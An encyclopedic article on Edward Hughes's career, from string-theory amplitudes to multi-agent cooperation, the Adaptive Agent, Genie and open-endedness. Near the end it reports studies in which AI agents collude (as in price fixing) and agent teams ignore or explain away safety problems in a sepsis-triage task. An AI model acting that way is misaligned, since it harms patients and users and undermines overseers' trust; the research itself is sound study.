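# Edward Hughes: career and research in multi-agent learning and open-ended AI

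## From theoretical physics to DeepMind

Edward Hughes is the chief scientist of Inherent, a London laboratory he co-founded to build AI systems that do scientific research. He trained as a theoretical physicist and then worked for at least seven years at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014 and merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. There he first studied cooperation between learning agents and later open-endedness, which he defines as producing a sequence of artifacts that an observer finds both novel and learnable.

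His present job title comes from *Ed Hughes*, a profile on the website of the Foresight Institute, a Californian science non-profit. The newest dated evidence of his affiliation is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026), which lists him at Inherent and as one of two equal last authors. Several online biographies are out of date and still place him at Google DeepMind. For example, the London School of Economics, where he holds a visiting post, describes him on its website as "currently a Staff Research Engineer at Google DeepMind".

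### Career outline

His earliest documented work is a physics paper from Queen Mary University of London, dated November 2015. A second followed in August 2016. His doctoral thesis, *CHY Formulae and Soft Theorems in N = 4 Super Yang-Mills Theory* (2017), has March 2017 on its title page, but he signed its declaration on 3 September 2017. By March 2018 he was at DeepMind, his listed affiliation on a paper about cooperation between learning agents. His LSE appointment began in March 2024. In June 2025, Air Street Press' *Edward Hughes (Google DeepMind) to speak at RAAIS 2025* still described him as a Google DeepMind employee. On 29 May 2026, Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* named him among Inherent's founders, so he left DeepMind between those dates.

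None of these biographies gives his first degree or the date he joined DeepMind. On his personal website, *Edward Hughes*, he says he was a choral scholar at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. Choral scholars are normally students, so he probably took a degree there, but he names no subject or year. The March 2018 paper is the earliest evidence of his work at DeepMind. He had joined by then and probably started in 2017, because research of that kind takes months. It is unknown whether he joined before or after signing the thesis declaration.

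The biographies also share whole sentences, which suggests that Hughes supplied one text to several organisations, so their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. His physics research is easier to check because the thesis and both papers are public.

### Scattering amplitudes

Hughes's doctorate was on "applications of string theory to particle scattering", according to his biographies. He completed it at Queen Mary's Centre for Research in String Theory under Andreas Brandhuber and Gabriele Travaglini, with a studentship from the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the British funding body for particle physics.

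When particles collide, quantum theory assigns each possible outcome a complex number, called the scattering amplitude, whose squared size determines how probable that outcome is. Hughes defines the amplitude as the overlap between particles of definite momentum coming in from the distant past and particles of definite momentum going out into the distant future. Adding up the squares over a range of outcomes gives a cross-section, which accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider can measure. UKRI's *Scattering Amplitudes and Novel Approaches to Field Theory*, the summary of a Queen Mary research grant, gives this link to experiment as a reason to study amplitudes.

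The textbook way to compute an amplitude, due to Richard Feynman, is to draw every diagram in which the particles can meet, split and merge, turn each diagram into an algebraic term, and add the terms. Diagrams without closed loops ("tree level") give the first approximation, and diagrams with a single loop give the first quantum correction. The number of diagrams grows factorially with the number of particles, but the sum often simplifies to a very short expression, which researchers in Hughes's field try to find directly.

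He worked throughout with one model, N = 4 super Yang-Mills, which he calls "a souped-up version of QCD", the theory of quarks and gluons. The model has extra matter particles and enough symmetry to make many calculations feasible. It does not describe the real world, but some of its results carry over to QCD. For example, physicists have used a calculation in N = 4 to recover part of the QCD result for a Higgs boson decaying into three gluons.

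### What the Cachazo-He-Yuan formulae do

Freddy Cachazo, Song He and Ellis Ye Yuan found a compact recipe for tree-level amplitudes, which physicists call the CHY formula after their initials. Take *n* massless particles with momenta $k_1, \dots, k_n$ and give each one a point $\sigma_a$ on a sphere. The points may not sit just anywhere. They must satisfy the scattering equations, one for each particle $a$:

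$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{k_a \cdot k_b}{\sigma_a - \sigma_b} = 0$$

A symmetry of the sphere lets one fix three of the points at convenient positions, which leaves *n* − 3 independent equations with (*n* − 3)! solutions. The amplitude is the sum of a certain expression evaluated at each solution.

Four particles make the smallest case. Put particles 1, 2 and 4 at infinity, 1 and 0, and call the position of particle 3 *z*. The one remaining equation is linear, with the single solution

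$$z = \frac{k_3 \cdot k_4}{k_2 \cdot k_3 + k_3 \cdot k_4}$$

The equations have two solutions for five particles. In his thesis, Hughes takes a five-particle example from a simple theory of scalar particles, where the answer should equal the sum of five Feynman diagrams. He uses a theorem about contour integrals to avoid solving the equations. This shortcut matters because the number of solutions still grows factorially, reaching 5,040 for ten particles.

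The recipe is attractive because only its last step depends on the theory. The points on the sphere are the same for gluons, gravitons and scalars, and only the expression to evaluate there changes. Cachazo, He and Yuan (2014), in *Einstein-Yang-Mills Scattering Amplitudes From Scattering Equations*, built such expressions from a common set of building blocks, in any number of dimensions, and obtained amplitudes in which gluons and gravitons scatter together. The sphere also connects the recipe to string theory. A string moving through space and time traces out a surface, and the physics blog 4gravitons explains CHY as a description of scattering in terms of that surface.

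### Form factors

The original formulae apply to particles that fly in from far away and fly out again. A form factor describes such particles scattering off a quantum field at a single point. The standard application is to the Higgs boson, which turns into gluons through a loop of top quarks. If we treat the top quark as very heavy, the loop shrinks to a point and the amplitude is approximately a form factor.

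Other physicists had already conjectured a version of the scattering equations for form factors of gluons, without supersymmetry. They added two fictitious gluons, *x* and *y*, which together carry the momentum of the field at the point. *The connected prescription for form factors in twistor space* (2016), by Andreas Brandhuber, Edward Hughes, Rodolfo Panerai, Bill Spence and Gabriele Travaglini, extended the idea to the supersymmetric theory, so that one formula covers gluons and their partner particles. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed what.

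They started from an older formula for amplitudes in twistor space, a set of coordinates in which a point of ordinary spacetime becomes a line. They modified it to include *x* and *y*, and showed that the result is equivalent to a supersymmetric form of the scattering equations. They then rewrote it in "link variables", which turn conservation of momentum into linear equations and make the formula much easier to use.

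The group checked the proposed formula in particular cases but did not prove it in general. In the thesis, Hughes confirms it for any number of gluons at the two extremes, where either two or all of them have negative helicity (helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion). A more telling test has four gluons, three of them with negative helicity. The scattering equations then have four solutions, which give four unwieldy terms. Each term depends on the fictitious gluons separately, and this dependence cancels only when the terms are added. Moving the integration contour replaces them with three simpler terms that depend only on the combined momentum of *x* and *y*. These terms match one for one the diagrams of an established method that builds large form factors out of smaller ones.

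Hughes also reports two problems he left unresolved. A competing formula expresses form factors as integrals over a geometric space called the Grassmannian. The two formulas agree in the four-gluon case, but with five gluons, three of them negative, a numerical check revealed no way to convert one into the other by the same method. He had separate, indirect support for his own formula in that case and left the mismatch as an open mathematical question. He also tried to extend the method to correlation functions, which involve no incoming or outgoing particles. The attempt produced $q^4$, where $q$ is the momentum flowing through, but the known answer has $q^4 \log(q^2)$. He suggested that recovering the missing logarithm might require scattering equations that work at loop level.

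### Soft theorems

The other half of the thesis concerns what happens when one particle in a collision has almost no energy. Physicists call such a particle soft. A soft theorem states that the amplitude for *n* particles, one of them soft, equals a universal factor times the amplitude for the remaining *n* − 1. If one scales the soft gluon's momentum by a small number δ, the tree-level statement reads

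$$A_n \approx \frac{S_0 \, A_{n-1}}{\delta^2} + \frac{S_1 \, A_{n-1}}{\delta}$$

The leading factor $S_0$ depends only on the soft gluon and its two neighbours in the ordering of the particles. The subleading factor $S_1$ is a differential operator that measures how the smaller amplitude responds to slight changes in those neighbours. Neither depends on the details of the rest of the collision. Amplitudes with soft particles contain infinities, and the proof that these cancel in measurable quantities relies on this universality.

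At one loop, physicists understood the leading factor well. They also knew the divergent part of the subleading factor, but only fragments of its finite part. *One-Loop Soft Theorems via Dual Superconformal Symmetry* (Brandhuber, Hughes and colleagues, 2015) addresses that finite part in N = 4 super Yang-Mills. The same group wrote the 2016 paper with Panerai.

Their main tool was a hidden symmetry. The particles' momenta, laid end to end, form a closed polygon, and in this theory one can compute the amplitude from the polygon instead of from the collision. The polygon's symmetries therefore also constrain the amplitude. Loop corrections break these symmetries slightly, by an amount that earlier work had established exactly. The group applied the symmetry to both sides of the soft theorem and matched powers of δ to get equations that any one-loop correction must satisfy. To solve them, they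 had to assume a general form for the correction. They call these assumptions reasonable conjectures and checked the results against direct calculation.

For amplitudes with exactly two negative gluons, they obtained the complete finite correction for any number of particles, which they describe as the first such result in a theory of this type. With three negative gluons, they calculated only the terms in log δ, for six and seven particles. They found that "universality holds within but not between helicity sectors", meaning that amplitudes with the same number of negative gluons share a correction, which changes when that number changes. The one-loop result is therefore weaker than the tree-level theorem, where the same pair of factors applies to all amplitudes. Hughes gave a seminar on the work at the University of Edinburgh's Higgs Centre, and the thesis documents two software packages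 for repeating the calculations.

### At DeepMind

None of Hughes's biographies explains why he moved from physics to AI. They list the fields he draws on in his research, but physics is not among them. The fields are cultural evolution, social psychology, economics, organisational design and meta-learning (the study of systems that learn how to learn), and some versions add ethics.

He held two titles at the company, Staff Research Scientist and Staff Research Engineer, which Foresight Institute lists without dates or order. He was a Staff Research Engineer when Air Street Press profiled him in June 2025, and the undated LSE biography gives the same title. The dates he was a Staff Research Scientist are not documented.

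Outside his main job, he is a Visiting Fellow at LSE, from March 2024 to February 2027 according to the university. He advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can help machines, people and institutions cooperate. He also mentors for PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.

LSE lists his expertise as deep reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and open-endedness. Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is usually to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. "Deep" means that a neural network chooses the actions.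 The same method can also refine a foundation model, which is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In 2026, Falck and colleagues used it to further train an existing language model with 27 billion parameters to replicate the results of research papers.

In multi-agent learning, several agents learn in the same environment and affect one another's rewards. This is harder than learning alone in an environment with fixed rules, because the other agents keep changing their behaviour, partly in response to the agent's own. A strategy that earned high rewards early in training can stop working later. The agents' interests may also conflict, in which case each can learn to do what is best for itself and leave the whole group worse off. Hughes's March 2018 paper is about this conflict between individual and group interests.

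## Research on cooperation between learning agents

In 2017, Hughes's DeepMind colleagues Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel worked with three co-authors to train pairs of agents in simple games that posed this conflict between individual and group interests, known as a social dilemma. In March 2018, Hughes, Leibo, Graepel and others moved to groups of five in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Nobody had yet got learning agents to cooperate robustly in groups of that size.

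### Cleanup and Harvest

The group used two games in which five agents move around a two-dimensional grid, each seeing only the area around itself, and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Each episode starts with the river so dirty that no apples grow, so an agent has to clean it before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no points and keeps the cleaner away from the field. Each agent therefore does best by staying with the apples while others clean.

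In Harvest, agents cooperate through restraint rather than work. An apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 5% with three or more neighbouring apples, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An agent that takes every apple in a patch earns the most in the short run but destroys the patch for everyone.

To check that these games are social dilemmas, the group forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, then compared what each earned. In both games, everyone did better when all cooperated than when all defected, but an individual could gain by defecting. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

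### Envy and guilt as rewards

The proposed remedy came from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had suggested that many people dislike unequal outcomes, including those that favour them, and they expressed this as a formula for a player's utility:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha B_i - \beta A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's own payoff. $B_i$ measures how far the player is behind, as the sum of the gaps to everyone who has more, divided by the number of other players. $A_i$ measures in the same way how far the player is ahead of those who have less. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and his co-authors loosely call envy, and the β term is a penalty for having more, which they call guilt.

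In the group's search, α = 5 and β = 0.05 worked best. Suppose, with these values, that one of five players has 10 points and the other four have 2 each. The leader is 8 points ahead of each of the others, so guilt lowers its utility by (0.05 / 4) × 32 = 0.4, to 9.6. Each of the others is behind only the leader, also by 8 points, so envy lowers its utility by (5 / 4) × 8 = 10, to −8.

The formula assumes that everyone is paid once, at the same moment. In Cleanup and Harvest the apples arrive at different times, so a comparison of rewards at a single step would mean little. The group instead compared running totals that fade:

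$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The discount factor γ and the setting λ together control how fast past rewards fade. An agent's reward at each step is then the points it has just earned, minus envy and guilt calculated from the $e$ values instead of the raw rewards. (The published equation has $e_j$ where the guilt term needs $e_i$, evidently a misprint.)

The smoothing also helps explain how such a small β can affect behavior. Suppose γλ is 0.9. One apple adds 1 to the eater's running total at first, 0.9 a step later, 0.81 the step after that, and about 10 when summed over all steps. If nobody else eats in the meantime, the eater's guilt penalty adds up to about 0.5, half the apple's reward.

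### What the agents learned

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy brought no improvement there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too much, which taught them to take less, but the fines used up a large share of what the group gained.

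Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires of the agents. In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt is to clean, since that produces apples for the others. Fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the agents have to stop over-picking, and a fine at the moment they over-pick discourages it.

The most informative experiment delayed the envy and guilt penalties, which removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. The penalties therefore seem to work largely because they are immediate. Learning algorithms are poor at connecting a selfish act with damage that comes much later, but they can more easily learn from a penalty that follows the act straight away.

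The method has several limits. Every agent sees the smoothed rewards of all the others, information that people and companies often keep private. The researchers also set the preferences by hand, including how many agents in a group had them, so the experiments do not explain where such preferences come from. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so the method needs a population made up mostly of them. It also needs many of them because, according to a derivation in the supplement, a defector's guilt grows with the number of cooperators, so guilt can sustain existing cooperation but does little to start it.

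### Reputation in human groups

Cleanup became a common test, but for years nobody checked whether people play it the way the agents do. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Hughes's co-authors include Martin Chadwick, Matthew Botvinick, Graepel and Leibo. The team had 120 people play in groups of five. For seven rounds, every player had a distinct colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. For another seven, the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden.

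People cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. They also took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories. The 2018 model does not predict the effect of anonymity, because envy and guilt depend on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them.

The group therefore gave its agents a concern for reputation. The new penalty has the same shape as the old one, but it compares an agent's cleaning with the group average instead of comparing apples:

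$$r_{\text{rep}} = -\alpha\max(\bar{c} - c, 0) - \beta\max(c - \bar{c}, 0)$$

Here $c$ is the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, cleaning less than the average is penalized much more heavily than cleaning more. These agents also cleaned more when identifiable, and they took turns.

The turn-taking is the stronger evidence for the model, because nobody programmed it. The effect of anonymity is less surprising, because in the anonymous condition the researchers added heavy noise to the data on who had cleaned, which the reputation penalty depends on. They also built in the assumption that everyone knows cleaning is the right thing to do. The work is older than its date suggests, since its figures come from an earlier publication, probably a 2021 preprint by the same nine people and Kevin McKee.

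### Work with Leibo and Graepel

rankdblp, a website that lists computer science papers, has about 20 works by Hughes and Leibo from 2018 to 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. About a dozen include Graepel, nearly all of them from 2021 or earlier. With Leibo, Hughes tried several other ways to make agents cooperate in Cleanup. In one study, agents earned extra reward for influencing what others did next. In another, they imitated how cooperative their co-players were. A third mixed agents with different social preferences, and these mixed groups did better than uniform ones. With both men he wrote the 2018 and 2025 papers on Cleanup and a research agenda for the field.

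### Training partners for people

The agents' interests conflict in Cleanup, but cooperation can also fail when everyone wants the same thing, such as when an agent works with a person it has never met. The usual test is a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game and reported that agents trained only with other agents did very well together but much worse with a simulated human. It proposed training agents with models built from recordings of human play.

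Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that agents can do well without such recordings. Hughes is one of the five authors. Leibo and Graepel are not, although Graepel commented on a draft. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each playing with a copy of itself. Because they start from different random settings, they settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. Save each agent at three points: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
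2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to play well with all of them. The partners cannot adapt, so the new agent has to.

The method worked much better when the training pool included unskilled partners as well as finished agents. Paired with a model of a human player, agents trained with the full pool averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for those trained only with finished agents. Paired with an untrained agent, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Adding more training partners helped up to about 32 and very little after that.

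The group then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained on human data. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though their preference for it over the human-data agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The human-data agent was trained on half of a set of recordings that had only five games per kitchen. The study therefore shows only that training with varied artificial partners can beat training on a small human dataset.

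*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later identified a clear weakness in this method. It describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the most efficient dish. All the training partners learn to make it, so when a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. Strouse and his co-authors had warned of this kind of failure. Their method assumes that the game's reward reflects what people want, and nothing in the training corrects the agent if that assumption is wrong.

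### The Donor Game

By 2024 the agents of practical interest were language models, which companies had begun to deploy to act on behalf of users. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether groups of these agents develop cooperative habits over time. Aron Vallinder was an independent researcher with funding from PIBBSS, a programme where Hughes is a mentor.

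The experiment used the Donor Game, with twelve agents that each start with 10 units. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets double that amount, so the group grows rich if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so they cannot return favours directly. A donor can judge the recipient only by what it gave in the previous round, what its partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

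After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents replace the rest, and each writes its strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. A run lasts ten generations, and all 12 agents in it use the same model. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

| Model | Change over generations | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
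| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation rose | 0.06% | Resources rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little overall change | 14.29% | Resources fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | Cooperation fell slightly | 1.65% | Little change |

An agent could punish a recipient by giving up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Gemini agents punished so often that they ended up with fewer units themselves.

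Without punishment, Claude agents formed cooperative communities in only three of five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities". First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. The researchers suspect there is a threshold below which a group becomes mutually selfish, but five runs are too few to establish one.

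When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference. The study covers one game, one style of prompt and groups of identical models. Newer systems have since replaced all three models, so their ranking is now of historical interest. The method can still be rerun on any model, and the most expensive of the three cost only about $10 per run.

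### An agenda and a list of risks

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places these experiments in a wider programme. It proposes cooperation as a research field of its own, to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. It also warns that the same skills can be used to exclude or coerce others. Leibo and Graepel are co-authors, as is Tantum Collins, who later co-founded Inherent with Hughes.

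*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, and conflict occurs when their goals differ. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although they should not, for example by fixing prices. The report lists Hughes and Leibo among its "major contributors" but notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

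The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between agents, lack of commitment and trust, new goals or abilities that emerge in groups, and security weaknesses. One of its main arguments is that making each agent faithful to its own user is not enough, because users may have conflicting interests.

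### Where the question stands in 2026

Experiments from late 2026 support that concern and show that problems also arise among agents whose interests do not conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model and working towards the same goals. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

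Teams chose safety less often than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so how a model behaves on its own is a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

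Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the job, checked the whole system less often, and tended to ignore or explain away problems they found. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

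Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user, a setup closer to Hughes's original dilemma. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

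In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (69.5%), though they could still read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions to book a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving every patient. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they were given a leader told to rank jobs by value.

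In 2018 Hughes changed what each agent was rewarded for, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues changed roles, instructions and permissions, which would count as institutions under the 2020 agenda. Both groups used models that were already trained, so we don't yet know whether training language models to take one another's outcomes into account would work as well.

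## Adaptive agents, world models and the case for open-endedness

In a later DeepMind project, Hughes worked on an agent that copes with unfamiliar tasks, rather than unfamiliar partners as the *Overcooked* agents had to. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) presented this Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which can work out a new task within a few attempts. Hughes and Feryal Behbahani led the team and set its research direction.

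### The Adaptive Agent

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls. Every task has a goal and some rules about how objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent often cannot see the rules. In one test task it has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients, so the agent has to experiment.

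AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA keeps its memory. The training algorithm adjusts AdA's neural network to earn more reward over the whole series of attempts, which favours behaviour that uses earlier discoveries. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. After training, the network stays fixed, and AdA stores what it learns about a new task in its memory.

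Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The researchers therefore kept a changing archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA still misjudged how much reward it would earn in its final attempt. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks.

Given more attempts, AdA scored higher on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 tasks the team designed by hand, AdA and a pool of 100 people improved at similar rates, though the comparison is rough because the people reported lag while playing. The people solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand.

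The team describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", but one of their tests gives reason for caution. AdA receives the number of attempts as an input, and a good experimenter with eight attempts might give up some reward in the first to learn more. But AdA scored the same in its first attempt whether it had one or eight. Bauer and colleagues say this could be the best strategy in XLand or a limitation of how they trained AdA.

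Later accounts put the number of tasks in XLand 2.0 at either 25 billion or 10⁴⁰. Both figures appear in the AdA paper. The goals and rules can generate at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, but AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, which the team drew in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues later wrote in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that the novelty of AdA's behaviour began to level off after about a month of training. They attributed this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network. The original results support both explanations, since larger networks and larger task pools each raised scores. When the team replaced the varied worlds with a single empty room, increasing the network's size eventually made it perform worse.

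The evidence for the levelling-off itself is weaker. AdA had not reached its final performance after four weeks of training, plus a week training the smaller "teacher" network that it imitated at first. In related experiments, progress had slowed but not stopped. The team measured scores and did not test whether people watching AdA had stopped seeing new abilities.

### Genie and AlphaProof

If a shortage of varied tasks limits what an agent can learn, one remedy is to generate environments automatically. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Genie* with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens after an action. They trained the main version on 30,000 hours of internet videos of 2D platform games. Such videos don't record the players' button presses, so Genie learned a set of eight actions and assigned one to each change between frames. A user can start from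 a photograph or sketch and choose actions to generate a playable scene frame by frame. This first version ran at about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames.

The paper lists Hughes as one of nine core contributors, for infrastructure and for research on the part of the model that predicts the next frame. His biography at the Foresight Institute also credits him with writing the final implementation. This is compatible with the paper's list, but the biography is the only source for it.

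He had a smaller documented part in AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) names Hughes among the key contributors. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists him 34th of 39 authors, but neither source explains what he did.

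### Defining open-endedness

The 2024 position paper on open-endedness has eight authors, seven of them from the Genie team. Hughes and Michael Dennis are joint first authors. The last author, Tim Rocktäschel, had given strategic advice on AdA and helped to conceive and lead Genie.

Their definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or scientific theories, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error when it has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and predicts the one at a later time $T$. The system is open-ended to that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Novelty means

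$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, whichever future artifact the observer considers, a later one will be even harder to predict from what the observer knows now. Learnability means

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Under this condition, the more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that both conditions apply to average errors.

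An error of $T - t$ meets both conditions. After 10 artifacts, the observer's error is 10 for the 20th artifact and 20 for the 30th, so the system is novel. After 15 artifacts, the error for the 20th falls to 5, so the system is also learnable. Taken literally, the learnability condition would fail if a single artifact taught the observer nothing, so real systems can probably meet it only approximately.

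A television showing random static is not open-ended. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so later frames are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones, and the static lacks novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to a random, unrelated channel, each switch may be a surprise, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, passes the test if we treat its successive versions during training as the artifacts. It found winning moves that professionals would rarely play. People who studied its games got better at playing against it, but it went on to find strategies that could beat them. It is open-ended only within Go, and it isn't guaranteed to improve forever. The paper covers such cases by calling a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. By this definition,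 AdA's limit was about a month.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model trained on fixed data is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned the distribution of the data, the model produces nothing new to that observer. They admit that it may still seem open-ended to people, who cannot remember everything it was trained on, and that developers retrain models on new data and models can respond to new material in their prompts. The argument therefore applies to a model in isolation, and is much weaker for one that keeps receiving new information and whose ideas can be tested externally.

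### Why ASI would have to be open-ended

The paper defines artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) as AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. It argues that because people and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too.

Fixed datasets are a poor way to teach this ability. Invention involves trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, and people seldom record that process in full. Hughes and his co-authors doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a suitable dataset in advance, though they do not rule one out. They think the fastest path is for the system to gather its own data as scientists do, by making hypotheses and testing them.

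The argument's weak point is its choice of observer. A superhuman system might make discoveries that no person could follow, and by the paper's definition it would then not be open-ended to people. The argument therefore shows at most that ASI must be open-ended to some observer, which could be the ASI itself.

The paper suggests four overlapping ways to make foundation models open-ended:

- Reinforcement learning can let an agent gather its own experience, while a foundation model steers it towards things people would find new and interesting. An early example is Voyager, a *Minecraft* agent that uses a language model to set itself tasks and saves the skills it has verified.
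- In self-improvement, a model judges its own output, finds weaknesses and learns from the corrections. It can also use tools such as search engines and calculators to go beyond its training data.
- Task generation keeps problems hard enough to be challenging but easy enough to learn from. This extends the method that selected AdA's tasks, with the internet or a world model such as Genie supplying the environments.
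- Evolutionary algorithms can use a language model to vary prompts or programs and select the best. FunSearch, for example, evolved programs that produced new mathematical results.

### The forecast about passive data

Hughes and his co-authors also predicted that improvement from scaling models on passive data alone would "soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach ASI. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, but this does not refute the forecast, because developers did not rely on passive data alone.

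AlphaProof shows the difference. According to Google DeepMind, it started with a pre-trained language model and then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of problems. Each proof that passed a computer check was used to train the model further. During the Olympiad, it also generated variations of the problems and trained on them. The model that Falck and colleagues trained to replicate research is another example.

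These successes fit the paper's advice to combine foundation models with learning from experience, but they do not show that scaling on passive data alone would have stalled. A proper test would compare models of increasing size trained only on such data. The forecast is also hard to refute because it includes no date or measure of progress. Using reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a system open-ended, either. AlphaProof's training began with about a million problems from outside the system, whereas an open-ended mathematical system would also have to find new questions worth asking.

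### Safety

The paper says researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem" and describes solutions to five groups of problems as minimum specifications for a system worth building.

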